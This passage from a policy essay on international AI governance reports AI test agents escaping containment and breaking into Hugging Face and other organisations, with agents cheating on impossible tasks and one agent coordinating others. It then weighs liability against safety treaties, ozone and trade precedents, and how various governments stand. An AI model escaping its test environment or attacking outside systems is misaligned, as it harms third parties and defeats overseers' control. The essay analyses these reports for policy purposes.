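The two readings overlap. The panel's third condition, a permissive environment, was OpenAI's responsibility, as the panel implies by mentioning neglected cybersecurity. If all three conditions were necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the attack. The readings differ on which condition matters most for the next incident, and some facts would help settle that.

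| Question | Answer that favours the panel | Answer that favours Tucker and colleagues | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the same models break rules when their tasks are solvable and their limits are clear? | Yes, often | Rarely | The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks |
| Did the agents' reasoning register the limits? | Yes, and they went ahead | No, because nobody had made the limits clear | METR found that agents recognised the attack was out of scope |
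| Did OpenAI have warnings that it ignored? | No | Yes | California alleges that it did, but no court has ruled |
| Do companies with much stricter security have the same problem? | Yes | No | Anthropic has disclosed similar breaches, but that alone doesn't show how strict its security was |

Researchers could answer the first question by rerunning the same models with working tasks and a properly sealed network. If the models almost never tried to get out, the way OpenAI ran its tests would be mostly to blame. If they kept trying, even a company with excellent security could be training agents that look for gaps in it.

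The third question is now before a court. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint lists earlier cases that affected a German website, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. A trial could reveal internal documents that METR had no mandate to examine.

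### Anthropic's disclosure and the European response

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, though these were not necessarily as serious. These incidents make it harder to blame one careless team. They fit the panel's view that training is at fault, but also Tucker and colleagues' view that the whole industry has poor incentives to test safely.

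The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

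The EU AI Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. The Commission also gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A treaty that covered only models on the market might miss an incident like this one, because one of the models involved had never been released.

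### Two readings, two kinds of rule

Tucker and colleagues prefer liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it. Liability has an advantage in this dispute because a court can decide who should pay for a break-in without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. California removed one obstacle to such claims in January 2026, when its law began barring defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). A legal non-profit relied on that law when it sued OpenAI in September. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

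The sums may be too small to change a large company's behaviour when an incident does little damage. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would total $400,000 across both defendants. The court could instead count misled customers, which would produce a much larger figure. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices. And a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. The panel raises this problem, along with the difficulty of proving what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care.

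The panel makes no recommendations, but its interpretation of the incident points towards rules that apply before harm occurs, such as requirements for secure testing, checks for rule-breaking in training, and independent investigation of serious failures. Its strongest argument for cooperation is that no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which supports a duty to share reports across borders.

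The two readings could therefore lead to different binding international rules. A liability treaty could let the owner of a German website sue an American developer in Germany and collect the money in the United States. A safety treaty could require every member country to make its developers contain their tests and report escapes. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't by itself show that either treaty is necessary, because California can sue OpenAI without one. The German and Australian cases are a better argument for a treaty, although the EU can already put pressure on developers that want to sell there.

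### How much one case can prove

The attack proves that AI agents can break into another company's systems without a person directing the steps. Anyone who had called that impossible was wrong. It doesn't prove that agents could cause a catastrophe, but it may reasonably change the estimate of p, the chance that such a hazard is real. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the incident would be if the hazard were real:

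new odds = old odds × (chance of such an incident if the hazard is real ÷ chance if it isn't)

Suppose a government put p at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thought such an incident was three times as likely if the hazard is real as if it is not. The new odds would be 3 to 9, or 25%. Under the invented thresholds used earlier, the government should still support the reporting duty (1%) and the $50 billion rule (2.5%), and still reject the ban (40%). To justify the ban, the incident would have to be six times as likely if the hazard is real. A government that started at 1% would end at about 2.9%, and should now support the $50 billion rule. Someone who thinks careless companies would have had such break-ins whether or not the hazard is real should use a ratio close to one and hardly change the estimate.

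The incident is very weak evidence of how often agents do this. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of those launched. A regulator couldn't apply that rate to other agents, because these agents influenced each other, which makes the 700 attackers closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. In a random sample of 30, METR found that nine had received work, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent.

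A count of similar events would help only if we also knew the number of tests. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Eighty incidents would be one in every 125 tests if OpenAI had run 10,000, and one in every 12,500 if it had run a million. The count may also be incomplete. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. There may be others that OpenAI never noticed, since it found out about this attack only because Hugging Face did.

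## What earlier treaties show about acting under uncertainty

The attack on Hugging Face left open how often such break-ins will happen and how bad they could get. States have acted under similar uncertainty before, agreeing treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and genetically modified organisms while scientists were still arguing about the size of the danger. In trade law they took almost the opposite approach, requiring governments to have scientific evidence for restricting food imports on health grounds.

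### The ozone treaties

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, concluded that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere. Radiation would break them down there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer would let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. States signed two treaties before anyone had confirmed this.

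| Date | What states did | What scientists knew |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Adopted the Vienna Convention | A theory and computer models, with no confirmed loss |
| May 1985 | | British scientists reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% since the 1960s |
| September 1987 | Signed the Montreal Protocol | Two rival explanations of the Antarctic "ozone hole" |
| March 1988 | The United States ratified the Protocol | An international panel confirmed losses over the northern hemisphere and blamed CFCs |
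| January 1989 | The Protocol entered into force | |

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) set no limit on any chemical. Its parties promised to do research, monitor the ozone layer and share data. They also promised to control activities "should it be found" that these had, or were likely to have, adverse effects. This was a vague trigger, because the parties didn't specify who would make the finding or how strong the evidence had to be.

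IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* reports that the Vienna meeting disappointed many people. But the meeting also empowered the UN's environment programme to start negotiating a protocol, a further treaty with specific obligations, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. When the paper on the ozone hole came out two months later, negotiators already had a forum and a mandate.

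Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the US Senate how little evidence the negotiators had. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he said that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had fallen. Most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly, since their models hadn't predicted it. According to NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, some thought chemistry explained the hole, while others thought winds were carrying in air with little ozone.

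Some of the best evidence for the chemical explanation of the Antarctic ozone hole dates from 16 September 1987, the day countries signed the Montreal Protocol. A research aircraft flew into the hole and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide, a by-product of ozone destruction, was high. NOAA reports that the two had shown little correlation on a flight on 23 August.

According to another NOAA account, the expedition's results had "an immediate impact" on the Montreal meeting. Some delegates may have heard about earlier flights, but Benedick dates the first announcement to about two weeks after the signing. On 2 October The Press (1987), a New Zealand newspaper, still quoted a scientist who called the cause a "complex interplay" of the two mechanisms. Benedick's version therefore seems more likely, though as a negotiator he had some reason to stress how bold the agreement was.

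The theory was unproven, but it had a good deal of support. About 150 scientists from several countries had worked for more than a year on an assessment of nearly 1,100 pages. In a 2001 address, Benedick called the theory robust and said it had been clear to negotiators that its probable consequences were global, fatal and likely within decades. Under the four-part test, they had a convincing mechanism and a large expected harm, but no observation of the harm itself. The evidence on loss of control over AI is closer to the reverse, with observed misbehaviour but no agreed path from it to a catastrophe.

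### How the Montreal Protocol allowed for error

The negotiators in Montreal made the rules easy to change. The original text, which the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988) printed, did this in four ways:

- The first limits stopped well short of a ban. Parties had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998.
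- The final cut was the default. It would happen unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.
- Expert panels had to report before each review of the limits. The first review was due in 1990, with others at least every four years.
- Two thirds of the parties voting, if they represented half of consumption, could tighten the limits for everyone. The change would normally bind all parties six months after they received notice of it, with no new ratification. (Adding a new chemical was harder.)

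The Montreal Protocol's first limits proved much too weak. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* reports that in March 1988 the panel that confirmed the damage put ozone loss over the northern hemisphere at 1.7 to 3%. Benedick recalls that holding chlorine at its existing level would have made the Antarctic hole permanent. The parties expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90 and replaced the cuts with phase-outs. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica, according to the encyclopaedia article *Montreal Protocol*.

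The ozone hole also shows that an absence of observed harm can be misleading. Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion, with no visible effect on ozone. Once it passed two parts per billion, ozone began to collapse seasonally. American and Japanese satellites gave no warning because, Benedick says, engineers had programmed the computers to reject readings so far below the models' predictions.

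### The climate convention

States adopted the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. In 1990, the IPCC had reported that scientists could not yet reliably detect the warming that greenhouse theory predicted. The chapter *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations* added that this did not mean the theory was wrong or that warming would not become a serious problem within decades. The IPCC first called human activity the "likely" cause of recent warming, meaning a probability above 66%, in 2001. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and called human influence "unequivocal" in 2021.

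In the convention's preamble, the parties acknowledged "many uncertainties" about the timing, size and regional pattern of climate change. They responded by setting a goal of keeping greenhouse gases below the level at which people would dangerously disturb the climate, and left that level to be defined later. Developed countries undertook to limit emissions with the "aim" of returning them to 1990 levels by 2000. The convention also set up a permanent scientific advisory body of government representatives and a conference of the parties to review progress regularly.

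This looks much like the Vienna model, but strong obligations didn't follow. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for developed countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Each country chooses its own target under the Paris Agreement of 2015. The American withdrawal from that agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes. Global emissions are far higher than they were in 1992.

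Over those three decades the evidence went from an undetected signal to near certainty, so a lack of proof can't be the main reason for the weak response. The cost of giving up fossil fuels and disputes over who should pay probably mattered more. This weakens the case for delaying an AI treaty until the evidence is conclusive, since conclusive evidence may not produce a treaty that works. Adopting a framework now and leaving obligations for later is also risky, because countries may never agree to the obligations.

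### Genetically modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000, deals with uncertainty by letting each importing country decide. Before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed, the exporter must notify the importing country. That country then has 270 days to announce its decision based on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. It can refuse the shipment even if the science is uncertain. It can change its decision when new information appears, and an exporter with new evidence can ask it to reconsider. The parties also review the whole protocol at least every five years.

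A similar treaty on AI could help countries that lack the expertise to assess frontier models by letting them demand test results before a developer offered a product there. It would do little about published weights, which people can download without any exporter notifying anyone.

The Cartagena Protocol also has a serious gap in its membership. The United States, Argentina and Canada grew almost all the world's genetically modified crops in 2000, and none of them has ratified the protocol. A treaty on frontier models without the United States and China would have the same gap.

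Modified crops are also one of the possible false alarms mentioned earlier. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale posed greater risks to human health than conventional ones. But regulators had screened those crops before farmers planted them, so the finding doesn't prove the protocol was needless.

### A legal test of sufficient evidence

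The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, directly sets a standard of proof. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from hazards such as contaminated food and pests. Under Article 2.2, a government may not maintain such a rule "without sufficient scientific evidence". The purpose is to stop governments from disguising trade barriers as health rules.

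Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient. The WTO's judges have read it as four conditions, all of which a government must meet:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on whatever pertinent information is available.
3. It tries to obtain the information needed for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

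In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body applied the ordinary rule to Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and Europe lost. The ruling said that a government doesn't have to put a number on a risk and may rely on a minority view among respected scientists, but that its evidence has to address the particular risk. Europe had general studies linking hormones to cancer but too little evidence on residues in meat. It kept the ban anyway, and the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs on goods worth $116.8 million a year.

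A dispute over apples tested the exception. Japan required American orchards to follow strict precautions against a bacterial disease called fire blight, including a 500-metre buffer zone. In 2003 the Appellate Body upheld a finding that the precautions were clearly disproportionate, because there was little sign that ripe, healthy apples spread the disease. It also rejected Japan's argument that the measure was at least justified as a provisional one, because scientists had studied fire blight for some 200 years. The judges held that evidence is insufficient only when it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk, even a qualitative one, so uncertainty alone doesn't make evidence insufficient.

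The SPS Agreement doesn't cover AI misuse or loss of control, but its test can be applied to the evidence about them. A government could reasonably judge that the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices are insufficient and temporarily restrict access to the most capable biology models. Under a rule like Article 5.7, it would then have to seek better evidence, perhaps by helping to fund a larger trial, and reconsider the restriction when the results came in.

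If AI rules used the SPS test, a government would have to prove its case and could lose simply because companies had disclosed so little. Negotiators who copied the test would need to add a duty to disclose.

Different treaties can apply different standards to the same product. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving genetically modified crops, and in 2006 a WTO panel largely ruled in their favour. The panel declined to take the Cartagena Protocol into account because some WTO members, including the three complainants, were not bound by it.

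### Do treaties work?

The widest study of treaties' effects found that most treaties don't achieve their goals. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published it in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they went through 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not.

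Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the one design choice associated with better results. Enforcement includes financial penalties and expulsion from a treaty's institutions. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Some treaties were associated with harm. Some studies found more child labour in countries after they joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, possibly because repressive governments gained credit for signing and faced no penalty for breaking their promises.

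Studies that measured treaties' effects from signature found the largest changes, while those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones and those that measured from entry into force found none. If most of the benefit comes from negotiating and making a public promise, a voluntary declaration might provide much of it. But governments may change their conduct at signature because they expect the promise to become binding, so the pattern doesn't show that legal force is useless.

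There are several reasons to be careful with the pooled result:

- More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of only a small, unrepresentative fraction. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties may have been studied too little to show a benefit.
- States don't join treaties at random. If countries with the worst problems are the most likely to join, a useful treaty can look harmful.
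- To combine very different outcomes, the researchers converted each one to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. With four times as much data, the same effect typically gives a Z-statistic twice as large, so the measure mixes the size of an effect with the size of the study.
- An average hides exceptions. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, and its parties have phased out about 98% of the chemicals that deplete ozone.

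The study is still a good reason to ask how an AI treaty would be enforced before asking states to sign it. Its finding on transparency is weaker evidence against reporting duties than it looks, because the researchers were testing whether transparency helped treaties reach other goals, such as cleaner air or fewer abuses. The immediate goal of a treaty on AI incidents would be to gather information, so a government could judge it partly by whether useful reports arrived.

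### Whether AI rules work, and what they cost

There is much less evidence about how well AI governance works, since few governance instruments measure their real-world effects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also calls the institutions that could independently assess AI "embryonic".

One of the few rules whose compliance researchers have checked is a New York City law that requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have broken the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. A treaty that let developers decide whether their own models were dangerous enough to report could likewise produce very few reports.

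The best evidence on the downsides of technology rules comes from privacy law. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the time the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that new arrivals fell by half. These losses are large but easy to overlook, because people don't notice the absence of apps that were never made. But the counts leave out the value of better privacy, and the law applied to almost everyone who handled personal data. A duty on the few developers of frontier models should burden far fewer small firms, unless it were extended to companies that only adapt those models.

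Forecasts of cost can also be wrong. According to Benedick, European and Japanese officials said that alternatives to CFCs were non-existent, unfeasible or too expensive. He once came across an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of a French chemical company. Within a few years whole industries had switched. In March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, a leading CFC maker, refused to stop production, then announced a phase-out three weeks later. But Dialogue Earth argues that progress on substitutes began long before the Montreal Protocol and helped to make it possible. The treaty may have succeeded partly because compliance would cost less than its opponents claimed, and nobody knows whether limits on AI would also cost less than their opponents claim.

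Negotiating a treaty has drawbacks too. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a paper on the tobacco treaty, warns that talks may fail or produce an ineffective agreement, and that any benefits come relatively far in the future. Officials who spend years negotiating a weak AI treaty also have less time to work on national law.

### How far AI resembles ozone

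The Montreal Protocol is the precedent that supporters of an AI treaty would most like to repeat. It had advantages that AI lacks.

| | Ozone in 1987 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule could count | Tonnes of listed chemicals | No agreed measure of danger |
| Substitutes | Under development for most uses | None that keeps every capability and removes the risk |
| Pace of change | Slow enough for reviews every four years | New leading models every few months |
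| Military value | Minor | Potentially very large |
| Independent check | Anyone could sample the air | Much of the evidence is inside companies' data centres |

Negotiators in Montreal could turn different chemicals into one number. They multiplied the tonnes of each by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage it does compared with a standard CFC, and added up the results:

calculated level = sum of (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential)

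In the Montreal Protocol's original list, each tonne of CFC-11 counted as 1 and each tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8, so 100 tonnes of each made a total of 180. AI has no measure as dependable. Negotiators could count the computing power used in training, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. Test scores measure capability more directly, but they can depend heavily on how testers treat cheating, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

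Treaty design can reduce the problem of AI's pace of change. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow between 116-fold and about 4,100-fold in the four years between Montreal-style reviews. Even a Montreal adjustment takes at least a year, with six months' notice before the vote and normally six months afterwards. In that year, tasks would become roughly three to eight times as long. An AI treaty would need reviews at least once a year, and probably a technical body that could update tests and definitions without a vote of all the parties, which would require states to trust that body a great deal.

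Verification is harder to fix. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, though countries had reported almost no production. Air measurements pointed to eastern Asia, investigators traced illegal production to China's foam industry, and the Chinese authorities cracked down. Scientists didn't need anyone's permission to sample the air. A secret training run leaves no trace in the air, although large data centres need conspicuous amounts of chips and electricity.

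Weak verification is more dangerous when a technology has military value, because a state that keeps its promise may fall behind one that cheats. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. Talks on autonomous weapons deal with part of the military problem, but hospitals and armies can use the same general-purpose AI model.

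Supporters of an early treaty can answer that the first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention, needed none of Montreal's advantages. It only required research, monitoring and the exchange of information, and it protected confidential data by having a designated body combine the figures before sharing them. A similar treaty covering AI incidents and test results would not require countries to agree on a measure of danger, and it would leave out military systems. Negotiators would also already have a forum when the next serious incident occurred, as they did under the Vienna Convention when the ozone hole appeared.

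Sceptics can point to the climate convention, which began in much the same way and has not stopped emissions from rising. They can add that the Montreal Protocol relied on trade penalties as well as shared science. Its parties had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing customers. This worked because the main producers had joined. With AI, the countries most able to impose such a penalty are also home to the developers a treaty would bind. The EU could close its market to models from countries outside the treaty, but its own businesses would then lose access to the leading systems.

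The precedents therefore support an early agreement on information much more strongly than one on limits. The ozone treaties show that states can commit before they have proof, provided the first obligations are modest and easy to revise. Limits on frontier models would need a working way to verify compliance and the participation of both the United States and China. More evidence about the hazard would not by itself secure either.

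## How governments differ

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted by 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. The panel assesses evidence and can't make rules, but the vote led governments to explain what they thought of the UN's role. Few of their reasons concerned how dangerous AI is.

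### The vote on the UN panel

The Assembly had created the panel by consensus in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It voted on the members only because the United States asked it to. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* summarises what the four dissenting or abstaining countries said:

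- The United States called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.
- Ukraine supported the panel, and even joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. It said that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.
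- The summary records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. It repeated the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. The call leaves open whether these frameworks should be binding.

The United Kingdom came closest to setting a condition about evidence. It voted for the panel but urged the members to agree on procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them.

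### Three kinds of objection

Governments that resist binding international rules on AI give reasons of three kinds:

- **Evidence:** too little is known, or the danger is exaggerated.
- **Forum:** the body making the rules has no mandate, or the wrong members or procedures.
- **Cost:** the rules would take away a state's freedom to decide for itself, or weaken its companies against foreign rivals.

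One way to tell governments' objections apart is to ask whether they would remain if the evidence of danger became much stronger. An objection that the evidence is too weak should fade. An objection to the forum would remain until someone proposed a better one, and an objection to what a country would have to give up could grow, because a more powerful technology is more worth keeping under national control.

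### What the United States objects to

American officials object mainly to the forum and the cost, and neither objection depends on how dangerous AI is. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission told the Assembly that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). A week later, at the summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

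President Trump has disputed the danger. On 21 September he dismissed warnings of an AI apocalypse and said that robots would not be attacking people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). The next day he told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology, and he rejected global control of it. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". That argument does not depend on disputing the danger, since someone could accept every warning about AI and still believe that losing the race would be worse.

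On 6 November Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). He may have meant AI in general rather than machines far more capable than people, since he had signed an order in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). Either way, the statement is little evidence of his position on treaties.

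A lack of evidence does not seem to be Washington's main concern, since the United States voted against a panel of scientists who could assess the evidence. Kratsios's rejection of global governance applies to any panel or treaty, however well designed. Lovelace also complained of the "non-transparent way" in which the UN chose this panel. The UN says that three of its agencies and offices reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese. Even if distrust of this panel is reasonable, it would be a reason to ask for a better selection process.

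### American controls at home

The US government has intervened in the release of frontier models. Trump signed an order for voluntary evaluation of these models and early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order, signed in June, asks for access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls this a de facto licensing system in its title.

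Officials may have imposed these controls because they feared an accident, or only because they wanted to keep the models away from foreign rivals. Either motive implies they thought the models could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The administration therefore had enough evidence, by its own standard, to impose a restrictive rule on a company.

That can be consistent with opposing a treaty. A government can lift a national order after 19 days, so the order needs less evidence than a treaty that could last for years. Kratsios could have argued that the evidence justifies temporary national controls but not yet a treaty. Under the argument he made, however, no amount of evidence could justify a treaty.

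The controls also show why other governments may want shared rules. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If American officials have found a serious danger in a model used worldwide, other countries may not learn of it.

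### China's support for global governance

China takes the opposite position to the United States on the UN's role. In Geneva in July, its ambassador Jia Guide said that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and emphasize building countries' capacity to use AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Jia also defended "digital sovereignty", meaning each country's right to choose its AI products without pressure to take sides. This is an objection to the burden of other countries' restrictions on technology, not to international rules in general.

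China is also building its own institution. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. That is about a quarter as many countries as voted for the UN panel. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists the organisation's principles and aims, such as making AI safe and fair, but no duties for developers. An American official worried about authoritarian influence would be unlikely to find this forum more acceptable than the UN.

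The chair's statement from the conference that opened in Shanghai the next day deals mostly with development. It calls for urgent action on the "uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power" and describes open source as a vital path to inclusive AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). China could therefore oppose a treaty that stopped developers from publishing the weights of dangerous biology models, because published weights are central to what it is offering other countries. Its support for global governance doesn't show that it would accept limits on models.

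China's official language about AI risk has grown stronger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). An essay in a party journal isn't a negotiating position, but the same month China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Beijing seems to accept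 that the hazard is real and that rules can reduce it, though it has said much less about what it would let other countries inspect.

### The Security Council meeting

France brought AI risks to the UN Security Council on 23 September, two days after the UN panel's brief on the attack on Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

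France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would make it a matter of international security and so part of the UN Security Council's job. This matters legally because the Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member without ratification. In 2004, for example, Resolution 1540 required all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI could take effect faster than a treaty, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, could veto it.

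The five took quite different positions:

- **France:** Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged countries to write rules together under the UN and to set up a global governance mechanism. He said that AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks.
- **United Kingdom:** Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that the AI companies' leaders were right to warn that preventing disaster could not be left to them. The UK will seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.
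- **United States:** Kratsios said that worries about control were not a reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global governance.
- **China:** Ambassador Fu Cong warned against technology blocs and "digital hegemony", and called on countries to promote open-source models.
- **Russia:** Deputy ambassador Alexander Lepkin said that reducing the risks starts with human control, but that each state should decide on the controls for itself. He wanted any dialogue to be between governments and to work by consensus.

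*Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports the British, American and Chinese remarks, and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports the French and Russian ones. Russia accepts that there are risks, and its objection is about the forum and sovereignty. But a consensus rule would let any single government block an agreement.

British policy is less settled than Miliband's speech suggests. "Global standards" could mean a treaty or a voluntary code, and by February 2025 the UK had met almost none of Casper and colleagues' goals for national law. The EU has done more than either country promised in New York, since it has its own AI Act and has ratified the Council of Europe's convention. Neither the Act nor the convention is a proposal for a global treaty on frontier models.

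The experts and executives who briefed the Council agreed more than the governments did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face all asked for better reporting or disclosure of AI incidents. Amodei also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify that states keep their commitments. Altman said companies shouldn't build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe, which would put the burden of proof on developers.

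Delangue, the least alarmed of the four, warned that science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions and that concentrating AI in a few companies or countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. But he still suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do. So a government doesn't have to believe a catastrophe is coming to support a rule that generates evidence.

### Answers to the four questions

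The table compares these positions against the four-part test. A dash means that the votes, speeches and laws described above do not show a clear position on that question.

| Government | Is the hazard real? | How large is it? | Would a rule reduce it? | Must the rule be international and binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Trump plays down the danger | — | Uses national controls itself | No, it rejects global governance |
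| China | Yes, according to Qiushi | Could threaten human survival, according to Qiushi | Yes, it plans more national law | International, through the UN, but legal force unclear |
| EU | Yes, the AI Act covers large-scale harm | — | Yes, it has binding law | Has ratified one treaty, on AI and human rights |
| France | Yes | — | Yes | International, under the UN |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Miliband endorses warnings of disaster | Yes | Wants global standards, but legal force unclear |
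| Russia | Yes | — | Yes, through national controls | No, states should decide |
| India | — | — | — | Shares the Group of 77's call for international frameworks |

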